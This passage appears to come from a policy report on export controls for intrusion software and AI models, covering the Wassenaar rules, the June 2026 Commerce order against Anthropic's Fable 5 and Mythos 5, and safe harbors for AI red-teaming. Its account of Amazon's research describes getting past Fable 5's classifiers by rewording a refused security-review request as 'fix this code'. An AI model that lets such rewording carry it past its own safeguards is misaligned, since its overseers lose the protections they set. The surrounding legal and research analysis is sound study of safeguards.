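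The same problem arose inside a single office, because US rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". An American engineer might have needed a licence before explaining a new exploit technique to an Indian colleague. BIS had asked companies how many such licences they would need, and Google answered that the rule as a whole could force it to apply for thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands.

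The Wassenaar controls also caused trouble for hacking contests, in which researchers win prizes for demonstrating exploits that the organisers then report to manufacturers. Hewlett-Packard withdrew as sponsor of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo in 2015 because of legal uncertainty about the controls, which Japan had already adopted. The controls therefore deterred legitimate work before any American rule existed.

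BIS expected to soften the effect by issuing broad licences. That might have helped a large company with export lawyers, but not a student who finds one flaw a year. Arent Fox's *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items* noted that the draft would substantially narrow the existing licence exceptions. Many penetration-testing products already came under the older encryption controls, under which companies could export them with far less paperwork.

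Some supporters of the controls shared the researchers' concern. In *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements*, Privacy International said the draft lacked "strong and clear protections" for security research and urged researchers to comment. The two sides mostly agreed on the aim but disagreed about whether the wording could distinguish spyware vendors from security teams.

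BIS never put the draft into force. The problem lay partly in the text all Wassenaar members had agreed to, so rewriting only the American rule would not have fixed it for other countries. In 2016 and 2017 the United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate the text.

### What changed in 2017

The Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) describes three changes that the members published in December 2017. The entries for equipment and software now refer to "command and control" of intrusion software instead of operating or communicating with it, which narrows them towards tools that direct an attack. A second change excludes products that only provide basic software updates.

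The most important change for researchers exempts technology from control when people exchange it for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for remedying it or coordinating the remedy.

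The exclusion depends on who receives the information and why. It covers sharing information with the camera's maker or the organiser of a bug bounty programme, but not with a fellow researcher who is merely curious. It applies only to technology, so someone who sends a complete attack platform abroad needs another way to avoid the licence requirement.

### The rule in force since March 2022

BIS published a new rule in October 2021 that took effect on 7 March 2022. It again requires a licence to export the listed items to any country except Canada, but an exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE) covers most sales and exchanges. The law firm Akin Gump calls the result one of the most complicated provisions in US export law.

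Researchers need ACE only when they export something the rule controls, which they often don't. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022), on the Export Administration Regulations, confirm that even unpublished exploits are not controlled under the new entries. Scanners that find flaws without exploiting them are also not controlled under those entries. Penetration-testing products with strong encryption usually remain under the older encryption controls.

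Whether ACE applies to a controlled item related to intrusion software depends on the recipient, according to eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*. Group D is the regulations' list of countries that raise security, weapons-proliferation or arms-embargo concerns, including China and Russia.

| Recipient | What ACE allows |
|---|---|
| Anyone in an embargoed country such as Iran or North Korea, or a national of one | Nothing |
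| Government users of Group D countries | Nothing, apart from limited transfers to police, courts and national incident-response teams in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan |
| Private users in Group D countries of national-security concern or under a US arms embargo | Items for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, and any item for US subsidiaries, banks, insurers and civilian health institutions |
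| Private users in other Group D countries | All items |
| Government and private users elsewhere | All items |

A company can also share controlled items with a private employee from China who works in the United States. This solves most of the deemed-export problem, but not for nationals of embargoed countries or for anyone acting on behalf of a Group D government.

"Government user" includes state research institutes and telephone and internet companies in which a government holds a quarter of the votes. BIS made the definition more specific in its final rule of May 2022, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Revised*. A partly state-owned phone company in a Group D country may therefore need to wait for a licence before importing a controlled tool to test its own network. A researcher may still send the company a written explanation of a flaw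 so that it can make a fix, because the 2017 exclusion for technology also applies to government recipients.

ACE is also unavailable if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system without its owner's authorization. This is close to the idea of authorization in the CFAA, but the exporter's own state of mind matters less, since having reason to know is enough. The limit separates penetration testing from spyware quite well, because a client who orders a penetration test has authorized it and the target of spyware has not. A spyware vendor therefore can't rely on ACE even when the customer is the police force of a close ally.

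The camera researcher can now send the maker her exploit and an explanation of how it works without a licence. ACE lets her share the same unpublished explanation with a friend in Germany. If the friend works for a private company in China and has no part in fixing the camera, ACE does not apply, and the researcher would need a licence if the explanation covers how to develop intrusion software. If she does the work intending to publish it, the regulations' exemption for fundamental research may protect her.

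### What the controls have achieved

Defenders of the controls argue that without a licence requirement, a government cannot see or stop its companies' sales to foreign security services. Italy's treatment of Hacking Team, a Milan company that sold spyware to police and intelligence agencies, partly supports this argument. In July 2015 an intruder published the company's internal files, which showed that its customers included Sudan and Ethiopia. Some of those sales predated the controls. Italy had given the company a global licence, a single permission covering many countries, and revoked it in spring 2016. Hacking Team then had to apply separately for each customer outside the EU.

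Because of the listing, Italian officials had a licence they could revoke. But they had approved the business in the first place, and they acted only after an illegal leak exposed the customers.

In 2023, German prosecutors used the controls to charge four former managers of the company behind FinFisher with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. Israel, by contrast, licensed exports of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware to governments that then used it against journalists. The controls let a government refuse a sale, but it can still approve sales to customers it favours.

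Bromley and Brockmann find other gaps. EU law has a catch-all provision that lets governments require a licence for unlisted surveillance products when buyers might use them for repression. As of their March 2026 guide, no EU country had reported using it. EU rules on human-rights risk apply to sales to armed forces and internal security agencies, so a sale to a private company that hacks on a state's behalf might escape scrutiny. Some firms sell hacking as a service, so a listed item might never cross a border. Public information about the system is also limited, as only 14 EU countries supplied data for the EU's reports on surveillance licences in 2022 and 2023.

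It is harder to measure how much the revised controls still burden researchers. Export controls were not among the legal risks that Park and Thomas's interviewees named most often. But Bromley and Brockmann report that companies remain unsure how the controls apply to testing in which they write new exploits for a client and never report a flaw to a manufacturer. Governments also disagree about whether exploits themselves are controlled. BIS does not control them, but some other governments have indicated that the same Wassenaar entries cover transferring them, except as part of vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who relies on the US position could therefore break the law in another country.

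### The Pall Mall Process

France and Britain launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to deal with the market for commercial hacking tools as a whole, focusing on spyware, hackers for hire, and the trade in flaws and exploits. In April 2025 it produced a code of practice for states. Twenty-seven governments have endorsed the code, including the United States, Italy and Germany, but Israel has not.

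The code is voluntary. Governments that endorse it commit to considering human-rights risks when they license exports and to limiting each export to a specific user with a lawful purpose. They also accept standards for how their own agencies buy and use such tools, a subject Wassenaar does not address. Pall Mall can therefore cover services and buyers that a list of controlled items misses, but it depends on national export laws to stop a sale.

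SIPRI's guide, funded by the British Foreign Office, recommends that these governments publish guidance on what the intrusion-software entries cover. It also suggests using Pall Mall meetings to share cases in which customers reach hacking tools through cloud servers, an issue that matters just as much for AI.

### Do the entries cover AI models?

The entry for software covers anything "specially designed or modified" to generate, deliver, or command and control intrusion software. A capable AI model can generate intrusion software, so whether the entry covers the model depends largely on the meaning of "specially designed". Under the US regulations, an item is roughly "specially designed" if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled function, but the regulations include a release for general-purpose software.

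A general-purpose model probably falls outside the entry because its ability to write exploits comes from the same training that lets it write web pages and fix bugs. For much the same reason, it is probably not a circumvention tool under Section 1201. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, may not even count as software, since they do nothing until a separate program runs them.

A prosecutor could point out that developers increasingly train models on hacking exercises and measure the results. The case would be stronger against a model fine-tuned to generate intrusion software, because the entry also covers software "modified" for that purpose, and fine-tuning is a modification. A company that tuned a model to write working exploits and sent the weights abroad would have a much weaker argument than the original model's maker. A model tuned only to find flaws would resemble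 a scanner, which BIS leaves uncontrolled.

The entry for technology is hard to apply to model weights for a different reason. Weights arguably contain information that helps people develop intrusion software, but the regulations control only the portion "required" for that development, meaning the portion peculiarly responsible for it. Nobody can pick out which part of a model's weights holds its knowledge of exploits.

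In January 2025 the Commerce Department created a separate control on the weights of some advanced closed models. This suggests that the older entries did not already cover them, although the new control addressed general capability, not hacking. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the rule left open whether a model as such is "technology". The government never enforced the rule, and BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it in November 2026.

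An agent built for exploitation is much easier to classify. If a company combines a model with software that launches exploits, evades detection and controls the machines it has entered, the product meets the description almost word for word. BIS considers penetration-testing tools controlled when their makers designed them to launch such exploits, and they are still controlled if a model chooses the exploit. The underlying model could remain uncontrolled while the agent around it needed a licence or ACE.

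Yet the company can often avoid exporting the agent. BIS told a penetration tester that running her software for overseas clients from a server in the United States is not an export. An American company that keeps its agent on its own servers and lets foreign customers direct it could make a similar argument. The argument would be weaker if the agent installed controlled components on the customer's network. Other countries may not accept it, because governments disagree about whether using software in the cloud without downloading it counts as an export.

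BIS does not control intrusion software itself under these entries, so an exploit that meets the definition is not controlled, whether a person or a model wrote it. BIS takes the same view of a program that meets the definition and also delivers further intrusion software. An AI-written worm that evades antivirus programs and installs more copies of itself may therefore be free of these controls, though separate rules on military items could still apply to an offensive weapon. Hacking itself is not an export offence, so these rules would not have applied to the break-ins by AI systems in 2026 unless a controlled tool or technology also crossed a border.

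A model's explanations may be more of a problem than the code it writes. Suppose a private user in China asks an American company's model how to build a new exploit, and the model gives an original, detailed method. That answer may be unpublished technology for developing intrusion software. The exclusion for vulnerability disclosure probably covers it if the user is repairing her own system. Otherwise the company may need a licence, and it usually can't tell which case applies. The company would argue that the model only combined published material, which is often correct but hard to prove for each answer. BIS wrote its rule for people who know what they are sending and to whom, but a company whose model answers millions of questions a day doesn't have that information.

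Published model weights are exempt from the regulations, just as published research papers are. The exemption protects researchers who share their tools openly, but it also means this kind of control can't restrict a downloadable model, however good it is at hacking. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish it and that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

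China has proposed controlling AI hacking abilities by name. Its October 2026 draft list covers 23 AI technologies and would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Naming the ability avoids the argument over "specially designed". But defenders also look for vulnerabilities, so the restriction could bring back the problem that Wassenaar's members spent two years fixing.

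In June 2026, the US government also acted without waiting for a new list entry, restricting Anthropic's most capable models by writing to the company.

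## The June 2026 US export order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so that evening it switched both models off for everyone. No earlier US export control had restricted access to an AI model. Commerce lifted the order after 18 days, before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful.

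### One model in two versions

In April Anthropic had introduced an earlier Mythos model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine several of them into a working attack without human help. The company judged the model too dangerous for general release and gave it to selected organizations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers found the same flaws. The programme began with 12 American technology and financial firms and soon added about 40 more software companies, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

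On 2 June President Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order that also tells prosecutors to prioritize AI-assisted hacking. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, would use classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones were covered. This part of the order does not authorize compulsory licensing of new models.

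Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. They are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 was for the public. Fable 5's main safeguard against hacking is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

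The government's framework did not yet exist, but a person close to Anthropic said the company had tested Fable 5 with officials before launch and had their approval to release it, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable 5 in the days after the launch. They found a way round the safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including those from Anthropic's rivals.

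The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. It required a licence for any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. By 10 p.m. both models were offline, though Anthropic's other models stayed available.

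### The powers behind the letter

Lawyers call this kind of notice an is-informed letter. BIS can use one to tell a single company that a particular export now needs a licence, without publishing a rule or asking for public comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that BIS has used such letters to require licences for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. BIS has often followed these letters with public rules. The earlier letters concerned particular customers, whereas the one to Anthropic covered all foreign nationals worldwide.

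Mayer Brown identifies the two powers Lutnick cited. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second, under the export regulations, allows an is-informed letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that officials feared this, but he gave no details.

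Military intelligence services would want a model that can break into networks, so the second power has some basis in fact. The order's scope is harder to justify, because it reaches users such as a German hospital, and the regulation does not mention all foreigners everywhere. Commerce could answer that a hostile service can easily open an account in a third country, but such a service can also use an account opened by an American, which the order did not restrict.

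The emerging-technology power has a procedural weakness, which two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives raised in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June. In the letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether the department had completed the interagency review and public notice that, as they read the Act, must come before it treats something as an emerging technology. They also asked whether other public models had the same ability, and how long Anthropic had been given to respond.

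The order applied within Anthropic because the deemed export rule covers a company's own foreign employees. Citizens and permanent residents are exempt, but an engineer in San Francisco on a work visa is not. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem the government was worried about.

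The Biden administration's January 2025 control on model weights was an ordinary published rule that applied to any developer whose model met the definition. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates the formal removal to 19 November 2026, although commentators often describe the May 2025 announcement as the rescission. The entry for weights was therefore still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. That entry would not have helped him much, because the weights of a hosted model stay on the provider's servers while customers use it.

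### Is using a hosted model an export?

The government's legal position is weakest on whether Anthropic has exported anything, because a user in Toronto who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not the model.

BIS's own advice goes against the order. Mayer Brown points to advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which BIS treated remote use of software as outside the export rules if the provider transfers no software or technology. Companies have relied on these opinions ever since, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026.

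A deemed export also requires the provider to "release" technology or source code to the foreign national. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS said in 2016 that a merely theoretical chance of accessing technology is not a release, because nothing has been revealed. Fable's users do not see its weights or source code.

Commerce's best reply is that access to a model gradually transfers some of its ability, because a rival can send it huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this, which is known as distillation. The essay responds that the deemed-export rule does not cover a program's machine code, even though a foreign engineer could reverse engineer it into something close to the source code, so the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a model's answers a controlled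 release either. The comparison is somewhat weaker now that AI models have made reverse engineering much easier, but BIS has not changed the rule.

Rozenshtein suggests a different theory, that some of the models' answers may themselves be controlled technology. The user certainly receives the answer, so release is easy to establish. But this theory justifies controlling only some answers, and Lutnick had restricted the models as a whole. To defend a complete ban, Commerce would have to show that Fable's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers. The legality of the order would then depend on how serious Amazon's discovery was.

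Congress seems to have thought that BIS lacked the power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled technology. The bill is consistent with BIS's three opinions, although an unenacted bill is poor evidence of what existing law means.

The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the president's emergency sanctions powers may not be an easier way to reach a hosted service. The sanctions statute exempts "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers.

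Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because earlier decisions treated published code as speech. But judges in the cases about digital locks accepted that code is speech and still let Congress restrict what it does, so the argument based on the export statute looks stronger than the free speech argument.

The government's case was strongest where the order applied to Anthropic's own employees, because staff who work directly with the weights have access to the technology itself. Yet this was among the first restrictions that Commerce dropped.

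### What Amazon's researchers found

Neither the government nor Amazon published the research, so the public accounts come from Anthropic and people it consulted. On the evening of the order, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen a demonstration in which the technique identified a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass.

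Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, gave a fuller and slightly less flattering account. It reported that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

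Anthropic sent the research paper to Katie Moussouris, who runs a company that advises on handling reports of flaws, and she describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then turned the results, through several manual steps, into scripts that test whether the repairs work. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work rather than a bypass, because defenders have to find a bug, fix it and check the fix.

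According to Rozenshtein, White House adviser David Sacks said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

The evidence on what the researchers got out of Fable 5 favours Anthropic, even though the company ran the comparisons itself and chose who read the paper. If Haiku 4.5 can write the same exploit, withdrawing Fable 5 does not keep that exploit from anyone. But the comparison covers only the tasks that Amazon tried, on flaws that were known or planted. A user who gets past the filter by rewording a request could try the same wording on code with undiscovered flaws, where the model behind Fable 5 is far better than Haiku. Anthropic responds that testers had spent thousands of hours trying to unlock Fable's hacking abilities broadly and that none had succeeded.

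Moussouris says that no developer can remove this ability without making a model worse at repairing software, because searching for a flaw and fixing it are nearly the same job. That is a good reason not to ask for a perfect filter, which officials reportedly asked Anthropic to provide. But an official might also conclude from it that a filter would never have been enough, and that a model with Mythos's skills should not have been released to the public.

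### The case for acting quickly

Anthropic's statements are the best evidence for the government's case. The company wrote that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model with filters in front of it, and Anthropic said that somebody would probably find a broad way past those filters eventually.

An official who believed this had little time to act. According to the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), the worry behind the executive order was that such models can find unknown flaws, write working exploits and run complex attacks with hardly any human involvement. Someone who discovers a bypass can share it with thousands of people the same day, while ordinary rulemaking takes months and the voluntary framework was not due until August. Withdrawing a model for two or three weeks does harm, but the government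 can restore access to the model afterwards, whereas it can't undo the theft of data.

Concerns unrelated to Amazon also preceded the order. Some weeks earlier, Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad, that were to get Mythos, and the administration approved the list. Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. According to Herrera and Nolan, The Washington Post reported that one was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company promptly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Other reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

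Unlike Amazon's research, this explains why the order covered Mythos 5, which had never been open to the public, and why Lutnick wrote about foreign intelligence services. Disputes over which foreign organizations may have a powerful hacking tool are close to what export controls normally deal with. The letter would have been much easier to defend if Commerce had limited it to Mythos 5 and to customers in countries of concern, though the question of hosted access would have remained.

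The government's account of the last day is less persuasive. Sacks said the order was a last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. But a source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had not heard of any national-security concern about Fable 5 before that day. Anthropic could have switched the model off in ninety minutes, but it could not have repaired the safeguards in that time.

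Many people also suspected that a grudge lay behind the order. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models of similar ability. This doesn't prove the motive, since the concern about Mythos had its own history, but Commerce did not publish its reasons, which could have addressed the suspicion.

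### What defenders lost

On 14 June security specialists sent an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. According to Fortune (2026), it had more than 125 signatories two days later, including the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Facebook's former security chief, Alex Stamos. The signatories complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders".

The organizations that had Mythos 5 lost the most, because they were using it to find flaws in their own systems and no public model matched it. Earlier that month Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organizations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. The SANS Institute, a training organization, argued that skilled attackers suffered less because they had already learned to combine several weaker models into a capable system and operate without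 export licences. Smaller security teams often can't build such a system and rely on one good model.

This is informed opinion, and nobody backed it with a count of delayed repairs. It is also in tension with the other main criticism of the order, that weaker models can do everything Fable 5 did in Amazon's tests. If so, a defender who lost Fable 5 could do that work with them. The government also had reason to care who else might get Mythos 5 if the model is so much better that losing it for two weeks was serious. The critics' strongest argument is that the order took Mythos 5 away from American organizations the government had approved, which did not keep the model from any adversary.

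The order affected foreign defenders most. Commerce initially relaxed the order only for organizations it named, and Anthropic described those it reconnected as American. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating to restore access for its other partners, including those abroad.

### What rivals did

GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with freely downloadable weights, came out the day after the order. Its makers must have finished it before Lutnick wrote his letter, so the order did not hasten the release and could not have stopped it. But the order left American customers without Fable 5 on the day a foreign alternative appeared. Moussouris wrote in July that the shutdown had inconvenienced Chinese laboratories, which distil American models, without slowing them down.

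The R Street Institute, a think tank, argued that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. That is right about models people can download, but the provider of a hosted model can cut off every customer within hours, as Anthropic did. The drawback is that the control works only on companies that keep their models on their own servers, which are also the ones that can monitor how customers use them.

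OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, in stages, starting on 26 June with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. According to Mayer Brown, OpenAI did this at the government's request and called it a short-term step towards wider release. No letter required OpenAI to do so. The executive order of 2 June describes such cooperation as voluntary, but HSF Kramer (2026) doubts that it is, because any developer could now see what might happen to a company that released a model against the government's wishes.

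HSF Kramer also note that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect information about users' citizenship. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality on 12 June, it could have kept the models running for Americans. A provider that wants to keep its models available under another such order therefore has a reason to ask every customer for proof of identity, which many independent researchers would rather not give.

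### How the controls ended

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Its technical staff met officials almost daily, and on 26 June Lutnick wrote again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes his decision that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The department listed the partners in an annex and exempted their foreign employees as well as Anthropic's own. Fable 5 remained restricted. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

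Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. At the same time, and possibly in return, Anthropic committed to let the government test its most capable models and their safeguards before a broad release, warn officials of serious bypasses, and give them computing power for research.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The Commerce Department had just shut the model down over the old safeguards, but researchers at its own AI testing centre examined the old and new ones and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

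Anthropic admits that the new classifier stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. A researcher who asks Fable 5 to repair her camera's software may now have the request sent to an older model. Moussouris predicted this, and it will affect more people for longer than the shutdown did.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a common way to score bypasses, so that companies and governments can agree on which ones are serious. The draft has four criteria: how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack would then take, and how easily others could learn the technique. Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. The framework would have given both sides more specific points to debate in June, although the companies writing it have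 an interest in where the thresholds are set.

### The lawsuit and the November rule

Legion LegalTech, an American company that sells legal software, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June. It had built its product on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the company argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and that a model's answers are protected informational materials. The Act exempts most decisions under it from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies, so a plaintiff's best argument is the one Legion made, that the Commerce Department lacked the power to issue the order. The department dropped the controls a week after Legion sued, which left little for a judge to stop.

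BIS addressed remote access again in a published rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, this time covering computing power, not models. A company now needs a licence to export advanced chips to any country if it knows they are going to a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop customers from getting round chip restrictions by renting the chips remotely.

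The rule puts its condition on the shipment of the chips, which is undisputedly an export, so it does not need to treat the renting as an export. Commerce could not use that method against Anthropic, which had shipped nothing. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. A company that hosts a model with strong hacking abilities still has no published threshold for when foreign customers need a licence. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish one using the regulations' existing temporary category for new technologies.

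## Company permission: research terms and vetted access to cyber-capable models

Since 30 June, when the Commerce Department lifted its order on Anthropic's models, AI companies have again been deciding which customers may use their strongest hacking tools. They also decide whether outsiders may test the models for faults. A researcher may have one permission without the other.

### How terms and bans deter testers

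The terms of service for a hosted model usually forbid things a tester has to try, such as getting the model to write hate speech or bypass its own safeguards. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found such bans in the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others. A company that catches a tester can sue her or, more likely, close her account, which can also end her other AI research.

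Longpre and colleagues compared seven companies and found evidence of an appeals process at only three: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. They knew of suspensions during public-interest research at those three and at Anthropic.

Some of the harm is that research never gets started. In informal discussions, researchers described waiting to see what others got away with and then staying within those limits. Some studied milder problems, or told only close contacts what they had found. Much of the testing moved to Meta's Llama 2, which researchers could download and test without risking an account. These discussions took place among the paper's authors and their colleagues, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem was. They are consistent with the Register's conclusion that the companies' control over their services was the main obstacle, which she reached when advising against a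 copyright exemption for AI research.

Some companies had already promised not to sue people who reported ordinary security flaws, such as those allowing unauthorized access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so their promises protect researchers least when the findings embarrass the company.

### The 2024 proposal for two safe harbors

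Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbor, would commit a company not to sue anyone who did good-faith research and followed its rules for reporting flaws. The company would treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, make no claim under Section 1201 and waive any conflicting terms. If someone else sued, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

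Under the second promise, a technical safe harbor, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, would restore any it had closed by mistake and would run an open appeals process. It would also promise not to limit research merely because the results might hurt its interests.

In return, the researcher would test only the systems the company listed, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If she came across other people's data, she would have to stop, report it and delete her copies. Sammy Azdoufal, whose scanner kept collecting data from strangers' vacuums, would have broken that condition.

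Under the proposal, protection depends on the researcher's conduct, not her identity, and a court could check afterwards whether she had followed the rules. That works for lawsuits, but a company has to decide immediately what to do about a suspicious account, when a tester's prompts may look the same as a criminal's. The paper therefore suggests that universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta had already let the University of Michigan act as an intermediary for research on its social media data.

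In response to an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered outside testers comprehensive protection.

### HackerOne's standard promise

In January 2026 HackerOne published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers if someone else sues them over authorized work. According to HackerOne's guide, the promise covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards and tests for unintended outputs, which older promises about security flaws often left out.

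Under the guide, the company also may not decide alone that a researcher acted in bad faith. If the two disagree, they should look to common practice in security research. The company also may not withdraw protection from work it already covered. These limits improve on the "sole discretion" clauses, although the guide names nobody to settle a dispute that common practice does not resolve.

The researcher must avoid harm and use what she learns mainly to improve safety, much as the Justice Department's charging policy requires. She loses the protection if she engages in extortion. She must also stay within the systems listed in the company's programme, because adopting the safe harbor does not add systems to that list. The commitments in HackerOne's announcement (2026) do not include keeping researchers' accounts open, so the standard gives them most of Longpre's legal safe harbor but not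 the technical one.

Neither the announcement nor the guide names a company that has adopted the AI promise. HackerOne includes its older promise for conventional security research by default in new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Adopters display a badge on their HackerOne page, so a researcher can check one company at a time. HackerOne lists Anthropic as a customer, but that does not mean Anthropic has adopted the promise.

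*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control over outside research. OpenAI selects members of its testing network through applications and commissions their work. Anthropic lets researchers do only what is "minimally required" to prove a flaw and asks them to coordinate the timing of publication. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* also requires them to comply with all applicable laws. The copyright exemption for security research had a similar condition until 2021.

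HackerOne's promise binds only the company that adopts it, and covers only AI systems that company owns or controls. If a bank adopts it for a customer-service chatbot that runs on another firm's model, the bank can permit tests of the chatbot but can't waive the model developer's terms. The developer could still ban or sue the tester.

The company's authorization doesn't bind a prosecutor either, though it makes a CFAA case much harder to bring. It also doesn't protect researchers from charges for other crimes. Longpre and colleagues note that in some places it can be illegal to make a model generate certain images, even for a test. They recommend that governments protect such testing themselves, by statute if necessary.

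### What vetted customers get

A company's permission to use its model for security work only reduces the model's refusals and does not authorize the customer to enter anyone's computer. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell this model access in tiers, and applicants must pass more checks to reach the higher ones.

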